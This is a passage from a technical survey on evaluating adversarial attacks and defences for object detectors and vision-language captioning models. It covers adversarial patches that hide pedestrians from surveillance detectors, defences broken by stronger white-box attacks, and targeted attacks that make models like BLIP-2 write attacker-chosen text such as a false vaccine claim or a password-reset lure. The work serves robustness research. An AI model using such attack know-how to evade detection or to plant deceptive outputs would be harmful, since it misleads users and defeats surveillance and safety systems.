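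These tests used DINO only as a transfer target, so its scores don't measure its robustness to an attacker who has its weights. Yahn and colleagues directly attacked a DINO model with a Swin-L backbone, and its mAP on COCO fell from 56.8 to 7.3, a loss of 87%. Although the two papers used different images and budgets, this drop shows that DINO is not robust in general.

An attack can fail to transfer even between two implementations of the same architecture. Winter and colleagues tested TOG's YOLOv3 attacks on two implementations of the model, one from TOG's own code and one from MMDetection, a widely used detection library.

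| Attack | mAP, TOG's YOLOv3 | mAP, MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

Both columns are for "YOLOv3 under TOG", but their untargeted scores differ by 57.6 points. An architecture's name is therefore not enough to identify an attack's target. A paper also has to state which implementation and weights it used, and whether it computed the attack on that exact copy.

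### Defences that failed a stronger attack

Li and colleagues re-tested three defences that adapt adversarial training to detectors. MTD (2019) compares the classification and box losses for each object and uses the larger one to generate training examples. CWAT (2021) weights objects by class so that common classes don't dominate the attack. AARD (2022) is the RobustDet detector that did poorly on COCO-O. Its discriminator distinguishes clean from adversarial images so the network can process them differently.

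The earlier evaluations used single-step attacks, or PGD with a step as large as the whole budget. From the clean image, one step of that size moves almost every colour value to the edge of the budget. Li and colleagues used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, which was the most damaging of the four step sizes they tried. The table shows AP50 for the detector SSD on PASCAL VOC at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Attack on classification loss | Attack on box loss |
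|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

AARD's developers reported an AP50 of 41.5 under the classification attack. Li and colleagues reran the attack using the released code and weights and the same budget, changing only the step size. AP50 fell to 0.7, lower than for the detector with no defence. They found that the discriminator worked only on large perturbations, so an attack could get past it with several small updates. In hindsight, AARD's clean score was a warning sign, because AARD lost less than one point while the other adversarially trained detectors lost more than 20.

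MTD and CWAT gave SSD real robustness, but no more than plain adversarial training on the ordinary detection loss did. The results were similar on Faster R-CNN, where plain adversarial training scored 19.0 under the classification attack, MTD 18.2 and CWAT 19.1. Li and colleagues write that AARD, MTD and CWAT all gave a false sense of security, but only AARD's robustness collapsed.

The evaluation did not include AutoAttack, because it is slow on detectors and some of its attacks are specific to classification. A better attack might therefore lower these scores again.

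### Starting from a robust backbone

A detector's backbone usually starts with weights from ordinary ImageNet classification training. The earlier defences started from these weights and used adversarial examples only while training on detection images. Li and colleagues instead started from a backbone that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, which has about eleven times as many training images as COCO. They then adversarially trained the whole detector.

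To keep training time close to that of ordinary training, they used free adversarial training. It computes gradients for the image and the weights in a single pass and updates both, repeating this four times on each batch. On PASCAL VOC, it gave almost the same robustness as training with ten-step PGD, which took far longer.

The next table shows their AP50 results on COCO, first on clean images and then under the classification attack at ε = 4/255. FCOS is a one-stage detector, and DN-DETR is a faster-training version of DETR. All three detectors in the table have a ResNet-50 backbone.

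| Detector | No defence | Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | Adversarial training, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

The robust backbone raised both clean and attacked scores for every detector, which is unusual for a defence, though the clean scores are still 13 to 14 points below those of the undefended detectors. On COCO AP, which is stricter about box position, the defended Faster R-CNN scored only 14.8 under attack. Small objects were especially vulnerable, with an AP of about 5 or 6 for all three detectors.

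The three detectors work in very different ways, but their attacked scores are within 2.5 points of each other when they share a robust backbone. Changing the backbone had a larger effect. Replacing the ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network of similar size, raised Faster R-CNN's attacked AP50 from 25.5 to 32.4. ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack was 48.8%, compared with 36.4% for the ResNet-50. The backbone that was more robust on ImageNet was also more robust on COCO here, but only two backbones were compared.

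Training an adversarially pre-trained backbone on detection data at too high a learning rate can erase nearly all of its benefit. On PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 32.2 under attack when its robust backbone was trained at a tenth of the usual learning rate. At the full rate, with the same optimiser, it scored 21.2, close to the 20.0 for a backbone without adversarial pre-training. Detectors with ordinary backbones improved slightly when adversarial training lasted up to ten times as long, but they stayed far behind those with robust backbones.

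### Training on a mixture of attacks

Winter and colleagues studied which attacks a developer should train on. They fine-tuned a COCO-trained YOLOv3 on VOC 2007 images altered with different attacks. In training sets that mixed attacks, they applied only one attack to each photograph. The table gives mAP at IoU 0.5, with the OSFD images generated using YOLOv3.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | OSFD | EBAD, ε = 50 | CAA, ε = 30 |
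|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 69.6 |

A detector trained on only OSFD or only EBAD was weaker against the other attack. Training on a mixture of the two nearly matched the better single-attack detector against each attack, with clean mAP only half a point lower than with OSFD alone. The mixture also did best against CAA, which it did not include. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to combining attacks with different effects, because EBAD mainly changes labels while OSFD also disrupts localisation. Mixtures of OSFD and CAA helped less, scoring at most 59.5 against EBAD.

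Adding clean images to the training set reduced robustness to OSFD far more than it improved performance on clean images. A detector trained entirely on CAA images scored 53.0 against OSFD. When CAA images made up only a quarter of the set, that score fell to 23.0, while the score on clean images rose by about two points.

These scores probably measure resistance to old perturbations more than white-box robustness. Winter and colleagues tested the fine-tuned detectors with the same set of attacks as before, and some detectors scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The version trained on EBAD scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 on images attacked with a weaker setting of EBAD, which would be strange if the attack had used the fine-tuned weights.

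Fine-tuning on clean images alone also raised mAP under that weaker EBAD attack from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the smaller gap between training and test photographs, but mAP would also rise if the perturbations had been fitted to the old weights. A new white-box attack on the fine-tuned detectors, like the one that broke AARD, could sharply lower all of these scores.

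## Patch attacks on detectors

A patch attack changes one region of an image as much as the attacker likes and leaves the rest unchanged. Against a detector, the patch is usually a printed square that a person carries or a pattern on an object. The perturbation budget ε can't describe such an attack, because pixels inside the patch can take any colour value from 0 to 255 while pixels outside it can't change.

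### Area, placement and visibility

A mask M, which is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, gives the patched image as

x_adv = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

Here p is the patch. The limits on the attacker are now mostly limits on M.

Papers on detectors usually set the patch's size relative to the object's bounding box. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) makes each patch half as wide as the shorter side of the box. For a person whose box is 100 by 300 pixels, the patch is 50 by 50 pixels and covers about 8% of the box.

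A patch's placement matters as much as its size. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) optimised a patch for the centre of each person, and the failures they saw occurred when it was off-centre. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes another patch that can make a detector miss every object from anywhere in the image, so an attacker only has to get it into the camera's view.

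Researchers have no agreed measure of how noticeable a patch is to people. A patch that fools the detector can still look odd to a guard, so some attackers restrict its appearance, for example by making it resemble camouflage cloth.

### Optimising one patch for many images

A printed patch has to work in scenes that the attacker has never seen. Attackers therefore optimise an average:

minimise over p the average of L( f( t(x, p) ), goal ) over images x and transformations t

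The attacker optimises the patch to minimise the average loss L over random transformations t. Each transformation puts the patch into the image at a random position, scale, angle and brightness, and L is low when the detector f gives the output the attacker wants. This method is called Expectation over Transformation, and Athalye and colleagues also used it against randomised classifiers.

Thys and colleagues optimised a patch to hide people from YOLOv2. They ran the detector on photographs to find the people, pasted the current patch onto each one with random changes, and ran the detector again. They then adjusted the patch's colours to lower the highest remaining objectness score. Two extra loss terms penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

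Lowering the objectness score worked best. When the loss also included the score for "person", one patch came to look like a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" score seemed to outweigh the "person" score. Such a patch may work less well against a detector that has no teddy bear class.

### The test images and their scores

| Test set | How the patch gets into the image | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
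| INRIA Person | Pasted onto pedestrians | AP for people |
| COCO, people only | Pasted onto people | AP for people |
| COCO, all classes | Pasted onto objects of every class | mAP over 80 classes |
| APRICOT | Printed and photographed in a real scene | Share of patches that cause a false detection |
| ImageNet-Patch | Pasted at a random position and angle | Classifier accuracy and targeted success rate |

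The INRIA dataset shows mostly full-body pedestrians. Thys and colleagues chose it over COCO because COCO's annotators labelled even a lone hand as a person, so there is no consistent place to put a patch.

APRICOT tests false detections instead of disappearances. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, made 60 patches, one circle and one square for each of ten COCO classes and three COCO-trained detectors. Twenty volunteers photographed the printed patches in public places, producing 1,011 pictures. A patch succeeds if the detector draws a box that meets three conditions:

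- its confidence is above 0.30
- its IoU with the patch is at least 0.10
- it is no more than twice the patch's size

A targeted attack succeeds only if the detector also predicts the class that the attacker chose. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later added pixel masks and more accurate bounding boxes for the patches, to test defences that find and remove them.

*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) tests classifiers. It optimised ten patches jointly against three older networks and pasted each one onto RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet test images. Each patch is 50 pixels square and covers about 5% of the image. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 predicted the attacker's chosen class on only 0.3% of the patched images, but its accuracy still fell from 64.1% to 48.6%, so the success rate alone would make the patches look harmless. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that their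 test has the usual limits of a transfer attack. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) extends this to COCO, using ten patches on 2,000 images from each dataset.

### AP for people and mAP over 80 classes

AP for people on INRIA measures only whether a patch can hide a pedestrian who is in plain view. COCO's mAP measures damage to a general-purpose detector, and it gives each of the 80 classes equal weight, although people are by far the most common objects in COCO. If a detector has an AP of 60 for people and a patch hides every person without affecting anything else, AP for people falls to 0, but mAP falls by only 60/80, or 0.75 points.

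mAP drops sharply only if the attack damages many classes, which usually means putting patches on chairs, cups and buses too. Papers sometimes combine the two settings. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains its patches on INRIA but reports mAP over all classes on COCO, at an IoU threshold of 0.45, which is slightly more lenient than AP50.

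### Covering an object also lowers AP

Any square of card hides part of the person behind it. To measure the effect of the pattern itself, an evaluator has to repeat the test with a plain or random patch of the same size in the same places:

effect of the pattern = AP with the control patch − AP with the adversarial patch

Thys and colleagues used random noise as their control. They chose a confidence threshold from the clean results and measured the share of people the detector still found.

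| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Optimised to lower the class score | 77.6% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.5% |

The clean figure is 100% by definition, because the detector's own output served as the correct answer. The class-score patch appears to hide 22% of people, but more than half of that effect also occurs with noise. The objectness patch is clearly effective even when compared with noise.

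Bayer and colleagues tested YOLOv10 on COCO val2017 images with grey patches added. Each person had a 50% chance of getting a patch, and extra patches could appear elsewhere. COCO AP for people was 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with grey patches. In the simplest of their four experiments, which covered ordinary and adversarially trained detectors, optimised patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average, so covering people accounted for roughly two fifths of the total loss.

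A grey patch is probably a better control for occlusion than a noise patch, since the texture of noise may itself disturb a detector. Many papers report neither control.

### Training against patches: PBCAT

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adversarially trains detectors on COCO with both patches and a perturbation of the whole image, limited to 4/255. Each object has a 50% chance of getting a patch at a random place inside its box, because a fixed position would reveal where the box is. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 squares and perturbs only the half with the largest gradients, by up to 64/255. Like AdvOD (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023), it starts from an adversarially trained backbone.

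The COCO test uses PGDPatch, which computes a separate patch for each object over 200 steps. The paper gives the patch's area as 1% to 5% of the object's bounding box, but its size formula can't produce a patch smaller than 4%.

Li and colleagues then tested the same detectors on people, without training them on INRIA. AdvPatch is the attack from Thys and colleagues. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover a person's clothing, and Li and colleagues tested them on rendered 3D figures. The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN, with each attack computed on the detector being tested.

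| Test | Ordinary training | AdvOD | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, PGDPatch, all classes | 18.4 | 30.7 | 37.8 |
| COCO, PGDPatch, people | 17.5 | 30.1 | 34.5 |
| INRIA, clean | 96.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| INRIA, AdvPatch | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| Rendered people, AdvTexture | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| Rendered people, AdvCaT | 0.3 | 39.6 | 56.4 |

PBCAT is well ahead on every attack and loses less than one point on clean INRIA images. But INRIA is an easy test for a clean detector, and the paper gives no clean COCO score for PBCAT, so its loss in general detection is unknown.

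Ten defences without adversarial training did worse. Jedi, the best of them on INRIA, scored 64.4 under AdvPatch, and none of the ten scored above 6.0 against the clothing attacks.

A detector trained on patches alone scored 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the full-image perturbation to training raised the score to 72.8. Li and colleagues suggest that training on both keeps the detector from overfitting to patches.

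Defences can rank differently on COCO and INRIA. For the FCOS detector, AdvOD raised AP50 under PGDPatch on COCO from 17.6 to 26.7, but lowered AP50 under AdvPatch on INRIA from 53.9 to 29.9. PBCAT beat AdvOD by 1.1 points on COCO and 28.1 on INRIA, so the COCO results alone would make the two defences look nearly equal. The two tests also used different attacks, so the choice of dataset may not fully explain these differences.

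### Results from 2026 on both datasets

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, present TriPatch, which uses one patch to lower the detector's confidence in people, shift its bounding boxes and disrupt non-maximum suppression. The table shows the mAP that remained when they trained and tested a patch on the same detector.

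| Detector | INRIA | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| YOLOv4 | 18.87 | 11.25 |
| YOLOv5 | 6.19 | 3.55 |
| YOLOv8 | 7.42 | 2.78 |
| YOLOv9 | 6.95 | 2.52 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.40 | 8.31 |

Like Thys and colleagues, Yan and colleagues use each detector's output on clean images as the ground truth, so every detector scores 100 before the attack. Their scores are therefore not comparable with Li and colleagues' AP50 scores, which start from 96.2 on clean INRIA images.

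Most of the paper's scores suggest that the attacks work better on COCO, although the paper says that they generally work better on INRIA. All eight same-detector scores are lower on COCO, as are most of the transfer scores. The transfer results are also hard to use because the table labels its columns as the detectors that the patches were trained on, while the text says that they are the detectors being attacked.

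The comparisons include no grey or random patch. Occlusion is unlikely to explain scores close to zero, but it could account for part of the drop on Faster R-CNN.

### Simulation, pasted patches and photographs

Digitally pasting a patch onto an image takes little effort and is easy to repeat. Bayer and colleagues fix the random seed, so two test runs differ only in the patch's pattern. But a pasted patch doesn't bend with the wearer's shirt or darken when the wearer is in shadow.

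Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) use the driving simulator CARLA in *PADetBench* to make test scenes more realistic while keeping them controlled. They argue that COCO is poorly suited to testing physical attacks because its photographs are fixed, and a physical attack changes the object before the camera captures it. In the simulator, they can apply a pattern to a vehicle, pedestrian or traffic sign, then render the same view with and without it. They can also change the weather, the sun's position, or the camera's distance and angle. The benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors in over 8,000 evaluations.

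PADetBench includes clean scenes and scenes with random noise on the objects, so it has a control for each attack. Its success rate, however, uses only the clean score:

attack success rate = 1 − (score under attack / clean score)

Suppose a detector scores 90 on clean scenes, 75 with noise and 45 under attack. The success rate is 50%, but the loss relative to the noise score is only 40%.

Photographs of printed patches include effects that a simulator may leave out, such as a printer's colour errors and card that doesn't lie flat. Lian and colleagues object that nobody can photograph two attacks under the same light and from the same angle, and APRICOT shows how much such differences can matter. Braunegg and colleagues also pasted the APRICOT patches into COCO images for comparison. The table gives success rates for patches designed to attack Faster R-CNN when tested on that detector.

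| Success counted | Patch size | Pasted | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen class | All | 50% | 17% |
| Chosen class | Under 10% of the image | 7% | 15% |
| Any class | All | 89% | 43% |
| Any class | Under 10% of the image | 80% | 41% |

In the first row, printed patches have two thirds less effect than pasted ones, which may be due to their size rather than to printing. Two thirds of the pasted patches covered at least 10% of the image, compared with only 11 of the 344 photographed ones. Among small patches, the printed ones produced the chosen class more often. The gap for any class remains, though size may explain part of it too, since a typical APRICOT patch fills only about 2% of the photograph.

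The rates for any class also need a control. Detectors often labelled the square patches as kites and the circular ones as doughnuts or frisbees, but they might also label a brightly coloured disc as a frisbee when it has not been optimised. Braunegg and colleagues did not photograph ordinary printed shapes to test this.

Li and colleagues argue that defences can be tested digitally because attacks usually get weaker in the physical world, so a detector that withstands a digitally pasted patch should also withstand a printed one. This is reasonable for defences, but an attack that works when pasted may still fail in print. Yan and colleagues tested printed patches on volunteers, but only at angles of up to 30 degrees and from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, which is much closer than most surveillance cameras are to the people they film.

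## Scoring captions under attack

An image can have more than one correct caption. For one COCO photograph, one person wrote "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and another wrote "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it". Both are correct, but Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) point out in *SPICE* that they share no words.

COCO has five human captions per image, called references, and a model's caption scores well if it resembles them. The usual metrics don't compare the caption with the image, so a model gets no credit for correctly mentioning something that all five people left out. Some words are more likely to match the references than others, since Chen and colleagues found that people are likely to mention an elephant if there is one in the image, but use a word like "bright" inconsistently.

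Scoring a caption against five reference captions is a compromise. In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) asked people which of two captions was closer to the references, then checked how often automatic scores picked the same one. A simple count of shared words agreed with people 63% of the time with one reference and 77% with five. Agreement kept improving up to about 50 references.

### BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, METEOR and SPICE

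Captioning papers often report several of these scores side by side:

- **BLEU-4** measures how many of the caption's word sequences also appear in a reference. It does this for sequences of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and penalises captions that are too short. BLEU-4 pools its counts over the whole test set, because a single caption often has no matching four-word sequence and would score zero.
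- **ROUGE-L** looks for the longest series of words that the caption and a reference share in the same order, even with other words in between. The score combines the share of the caption and the share of the reference that this series covers.
- **METEOR** pairs the words of the caption with those of a reference. It accepts synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of a word, and lowers the score if the matches are scattered in many short fragments.
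- **SPICE** uses a parser to turn captions into sets of objects, attributes and relations. From "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" it extracts facts such as "there is a girl", "the girl is young" and "the girl is on top of the court". The score combines the share of the caption's facts that are in the references with the share of the references' facts that are in the caption. It runs from 0 to 1.

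### CIDEr step by step

CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are specific to an image. The calculation goes as follows:

1. List every sequence of one to four consecutive words in the model's caption and in each reference.
2. Give each sequence a TF-IDF weight (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

   weight = times it occurs in the caption × log( number of images / number of images with it in any reference )

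3. For each sequence length, treat a caption's weights as a vector and calculate the cosine similarity between the model's caption c and a reference r:

   similarity = (c · r) / (‖c‖ ‖r‖)

4. Average the similarity over the references, then over the four lengths.

The word "a" appears in the references for almost every image, so its weight is close to zero. "Giraffe" appears in the references for few images, so its weight is high. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors have the same proportions and 0 if the captions share no weighted sequences.

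Most papers that report CIDEr on COCO use a version called CIDEr-D, which COCO's evaluation server adopted. Vedantam and colleagues designed it to be harder to game. It no longer reduces words to their stems, so "dog" and "dogs" don't match, and it gives no extra credit for repeating a phrase more often than the reference does. It also adds a length penalty and multiplies the result by 10:

CIDEr-D = 10 × average of [ exp(−d²/72) × similarity ]

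Here d is the difference in length between the caption and the reference, in words. A caption that is six words too long keeps 61% of its score, but one that is twenty words too long keeps only 0.4%. A vision-language model that accurately describes a photograph in 30 words therefore scores almost zero if the references have ten words each. An attack that only made a model's captions longer would look like a success.

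### A dog, a bear and a pizza

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and one of them has the single reference caption "a man sits on a bench with a dog". After an attack, the model writes "a man sits on a bench with a bear".

The table uses invented frequencies and base-10 logarithms (the base cancels out in the cosine). A sequence has a weight of 1 if it occurs for 100 images, 2 if it occurs for ten, and 3 if it occurs for one. The sequences "a", "on", "with", "on a" and "with a" occur for every image, so their weight is 0 and the table omits them. Each sequence with "bear" has the same weight as the matching one with "dog".

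| Length | Weighted sequences in the reference | Sum of squared weights | Part lost with "bear" | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man 1, sits 1, bench 2, dog 2 | 10 | 4 | 6/10 = 0.600 |
| 2 | a man 1, man sits 2, sits on 1, a bench 2, bench with 3, a dog 2 | 23 | 4 | 19/23 = 0.826 |
| 3 | a man sits 2, man sits on 2, sits on a 1, on a bench 2, a bench with 3, bench with a 3, with a dog 3 | 40 | 9 | 31/40 = 0.775 |
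| 4 | a man sits on 2, man sits on a 2, sits on a bench 2, on a bench with 3, a bench with a 3, bench with a dog 3 | 39 | 9 | 30/39 = 0.769 |

The mean similarity is 0.743. The two captions have the same length, so there is no penalty and CIDEr-D is 7.43. A perfect copy of the reference would score 10, so the caption gets about three quarters of the possible score even though it mentions a bear.

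The drop in score depends partly on where the wrong word is. "Dog" comes last, so it belongs to only one sequence of each length, while "bench" is in the middle and belongs to ten sequences in all. Replacing "bench" with an equally rare word such as "couch" would reduce the score to 4.22, although most people would probably consider "bear" a worse mistake.

The next table adds an unrelated caption and a correct paraphrase, each nine words long like the reference.

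| Caption | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man sits on a bench with a bear | 0.86 | 0.89 | 7.43 |
| a pizza sits on a table with a fork | 0 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| a guy and his puppy share a park seat | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

The pizza caption is unrelated to the photograph, but it matches or beats the correct paraphrase on all three scores. ROUGE-L is the most misleading, because "a … sits on a … with a …" counts as six matching words out of nine. CIDEr-D gives those common words little or no weight, so it scores the pizza caption close to zero.

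With five references, the paraphrase would probably score higher, because another annotator might have written "guy" or "puppy". But extra references do little to reveal the error in the bear caption. SPICE is more sensitive to that error. If the parser extracts five facts from the reference (a man, a bench, a dog, the man sits on the bench, the man is with the dog), the bear caption matches three of them and scores 0.6.

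### High and low CIDEr scores

Many papers multiply CIDEr-D by 100, so the bear caption would score 743. On this scale, Schlarmann and Hein, writing in 2023, cite 155.1 as the best COCO score at the time. The formula limits CIDEr-D to 10, or 1,000 on the larger scale, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1, although Schlarmann and Hein say that CIDEr has no fixed upper bound.

No model gets near 1,000 on COCO, because a caption would have to match all five references. A caption that copies one reference exactly and shares nothing with the other four scores 200.

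People score much lower than the best models. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for every COCO test image and scored these captions as if a model had written them. Their CIDEr score was 85.4 against five references and 91.0 against 40. The best models' higher scores don't mean that they describe images better than people do. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches what most people write, and Vedantam and colleagues warn that the most typical caption is often not the one people judge best.

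The lower end of the scale matters more for attacks. Schlarmann and Hein shuffled 1,000 true COCO captions among their images, so that the captions were well written but described the wrong photographs. Over 100 shuffles, the mean CIDEr score was 3.01, with a standard deviation of 0.81. If a model scores about 3 after an attack, its captions fit the images no better than human captions of random COCO photographs.

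Scores below 3 are possible, but an evaluator learns little more from them. Shuffled captions still share common COCO phrases with the reference captions, whereas one of Schlarmann and Hein's attacks made the model write "Armadillo is riding armadillo", which is unlikely to share any. If one attack reduces CIDEr to 2.5 and another to 1.5, both have removed nearly all the useful information from the captions, and the second may only have made the wording stranger.

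### Does scoring 500 images change the scale?

CIDEr's weights depend on how many images have a given word sequence in their reference captions, so an evaluator has to decide which images to count. The Python version of CIDEr-D in RL4LMs, a library for training language models, counts only the images in the current test. Vedantam's evaluation code does the same by default.

The size of the test set then affects the weights of rare sequences. With natural logarithms, a sequence that occurs for only one image has a weight of 6.2 in a test of 500 images and 8.5 in a test of 5,000. A sequence that occurs for 2% of images has a weight of 3.9 in both.

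The number of test images usually affects the final score much less than it affects these figures, because cosine similarity depends only on the relative weights. Suppose the bear example came from a test of 100 images instead of 1,000, with the common sequences appearing in the same proportion of images. Only the weights of 3 would change, to 2. The bear caption would score 7.63 instead of 7.43, and the pizza caption 0.50 instead of 0.43. Testing 500 images instead of 5,000 therefore shifts CIDEr slightly but does not multiply it by a fixed factor.

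With only one image, the method gives a score of zero whatever the model writes, because every sequence in the references occurs for every image in the set and so has a weight of log(1/1) = 0. For small tests, Vedantam's code includes fixed frequencies from COCO's validation set. OpenDCAI's evaluation tool uses them by default, so two papers can report different "CIDEr" scores for the same captions.

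Implementations also differ in how they split text into words. COCO's server removes punctuation, for example, but the RL4LMs version keeps it and counts a full stop as a word.

None of this affects a comparison of one model before and after an attack, as long as the images and software stay the same, because the weights come from the references, which the attack doesn't change.

### How well the scores agree with people

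Vedantam and colleagues tested CIDEr on pairs of human captions. When one caption described the right image and the other described a different one, CIDEr matched human judgments on 99.7% of pairs. When both described the right image, it matched them on 71.8%. The other scores showed the same pattern, with BLEU-4 at 97.7% and 64.8%. CIDEr can therefore reliably detect an attack that replaces the whole caption, but it is much less reliable at detecting subtle damage. These tests used up to 48 references per image, so agreement with human judgments may be lower with COCO's five.

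Anderson and colleagues compared scores with human ratings of 15 captioning systems and one set of human captions from COCO's 2015 captioning challenge. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Score | Judged as good as a human caption | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.55 |
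| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.63 |

For attacks, the correctness column is probably more relevant than the first column, which is often quoted as evidence against CIDEr and BLEU. On correctness, CIDEr and METEOR come close to SPICE. But these correlations are for whole systems on ordinary images, so they don't show that the metrics are reliable for single captions or for the odd sentences that some attacks produce. SPICE also ignores grammar, so a garbled caption with the right objects and relations could still score well.

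Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, report several scores for the same captions. They used a CLIP encoder to compute attacks on 1,000 COCO images at ε = 8/255, then captioned the images with the vision-language model BLIP-2. BLEU-1 counts only single words.

| Score | Clean | Attacked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.760 | 0.400 | 53% |
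| ROUGE | 0.589 | 0.295 | 50% |
| METEOR | 0.282 | 0.088 | 31% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.373 | 0.056 | 15% |
| SPICE | 0.226 | 0.025 | 11% |
| CIDEr | 1.291 | 0.072 | 6% |

The attack appears to halve caption quality or destroy it almost completely, depending on the score. Much of what remains in BLEU-1 and ROUGE probably comes from common words, as in the pizza example. The percentage lost is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the score for unrelated captions, like Schlarmann and Hein's figure of 3.01 for CIDEr. However, when Silva and colleagues tested five attacks on these images, every score ranked the attacks in the same order.

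### Did the model write the attacker's text?

After a targeted attack, a low CIDEr score against the human captions shows that the model no longer describes the photograph, but not that it wrote the text the attacker chose.

Schlarmann and Hein score targeted attacks in two ways. The first is the success rate, which is the share of outputs that contain the exact target text. For the second, they cut the output to the same number of words as the target and compute BLEU-4 with the target as the reference.

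The first measure is strict. One target was "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination". If the model writes "after a vaccination", the attack fails, although a reader would be misled in the same way. BLEU-4 gives partial credit. The nine-word output is cut to the target's length of eight words, so it ends in "after a". The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the target are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, which gives a BLEU-4 of 84 out of 100. In one setting with this target, the success rate was 23.2% and BLEU-4 was 37.5, so some of the failed attacks had probably produced part of the text.

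Cutting the output can also lower an attack's score. Suppose the target is "Please reset your password" and the model writes "A photo. Please reset your password". The attack succeeds on the first measure because the output contains the target. But BLEU-4 scores only the cut output, "A photo Please reset", which has no four-word sequence in common with the target.

Schlarmann and Hein reject CIDEr for this purpose because its TF-IDF weights reduce the importance of the target text. In the standard code, if the attacker uses one target for all images, every sequence in the target occurs for every image and so has a weight of zero. An attack that produced the target perfectly every time would then score 0. Fixed COCO frequencies, or a different target for each image, would avoid this.

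### CLIPScore, text similarity and model judges

The original version of CLIPScore compares a caption with the image, so it needs no reference captions. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score depends on the cosine similarity between them. A correct paraphrase can therefore score well even if it shares no words with COCO's captions.

Many vision-language models read images with CLIP, which CLIPScore also uses, so an attack on the model may fool the score too. Silva and colleagues attacked a CLIP encoder at ε = 2/255 and used it to rank captions by how well they matched each altered image. For 99.8% of COCO images, it did not rank a correct caption first. CLIPScore calculated with that encoder on the attacked images could give a low score to a model that resisted the attack and wrote a correct caption, and a high score to a model that was fooled.

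The simplest solution is to calculate CLIPScore on the clean image. Using a different encoder could also help, since attacks often transfer poorly. When Silva and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, the attack prevented a correct caption from ranking first for only 6.4% of Flickr30k images.

Some papers compare the generated caption with human captions as text, which keeps the attacked image out of the scoring. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) call their score CLIPScore but describe it as the similarity between generated and human captions. For the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score fell only from 0.858 to 0.753 under attack, while accuracy on a question-answering test fell from 0.862 to 0.445. The attack may have damaged the captions less than the answers, or the score may be high for almost any two captions. Scoring captions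 shuffled between images would help to show which explanation is right.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) compares captions on COCO using Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors. LLaVA's score fell from 0.722 on clean images to 0.268 under one of the paper's attacks. This drop is much larger than the one Xu and colleagues found, but the attacks were different, so it doesn't prove that Sentence-BERT is the more sensitive score. Kadvil and colleagues write that Sentence-BERT scores correlate strongly with human judgement of whether two texts have the same content, but a strong correlation on ordinary sentences would not guarantee that the score will fall when a caption has "bear" in place of "dog".

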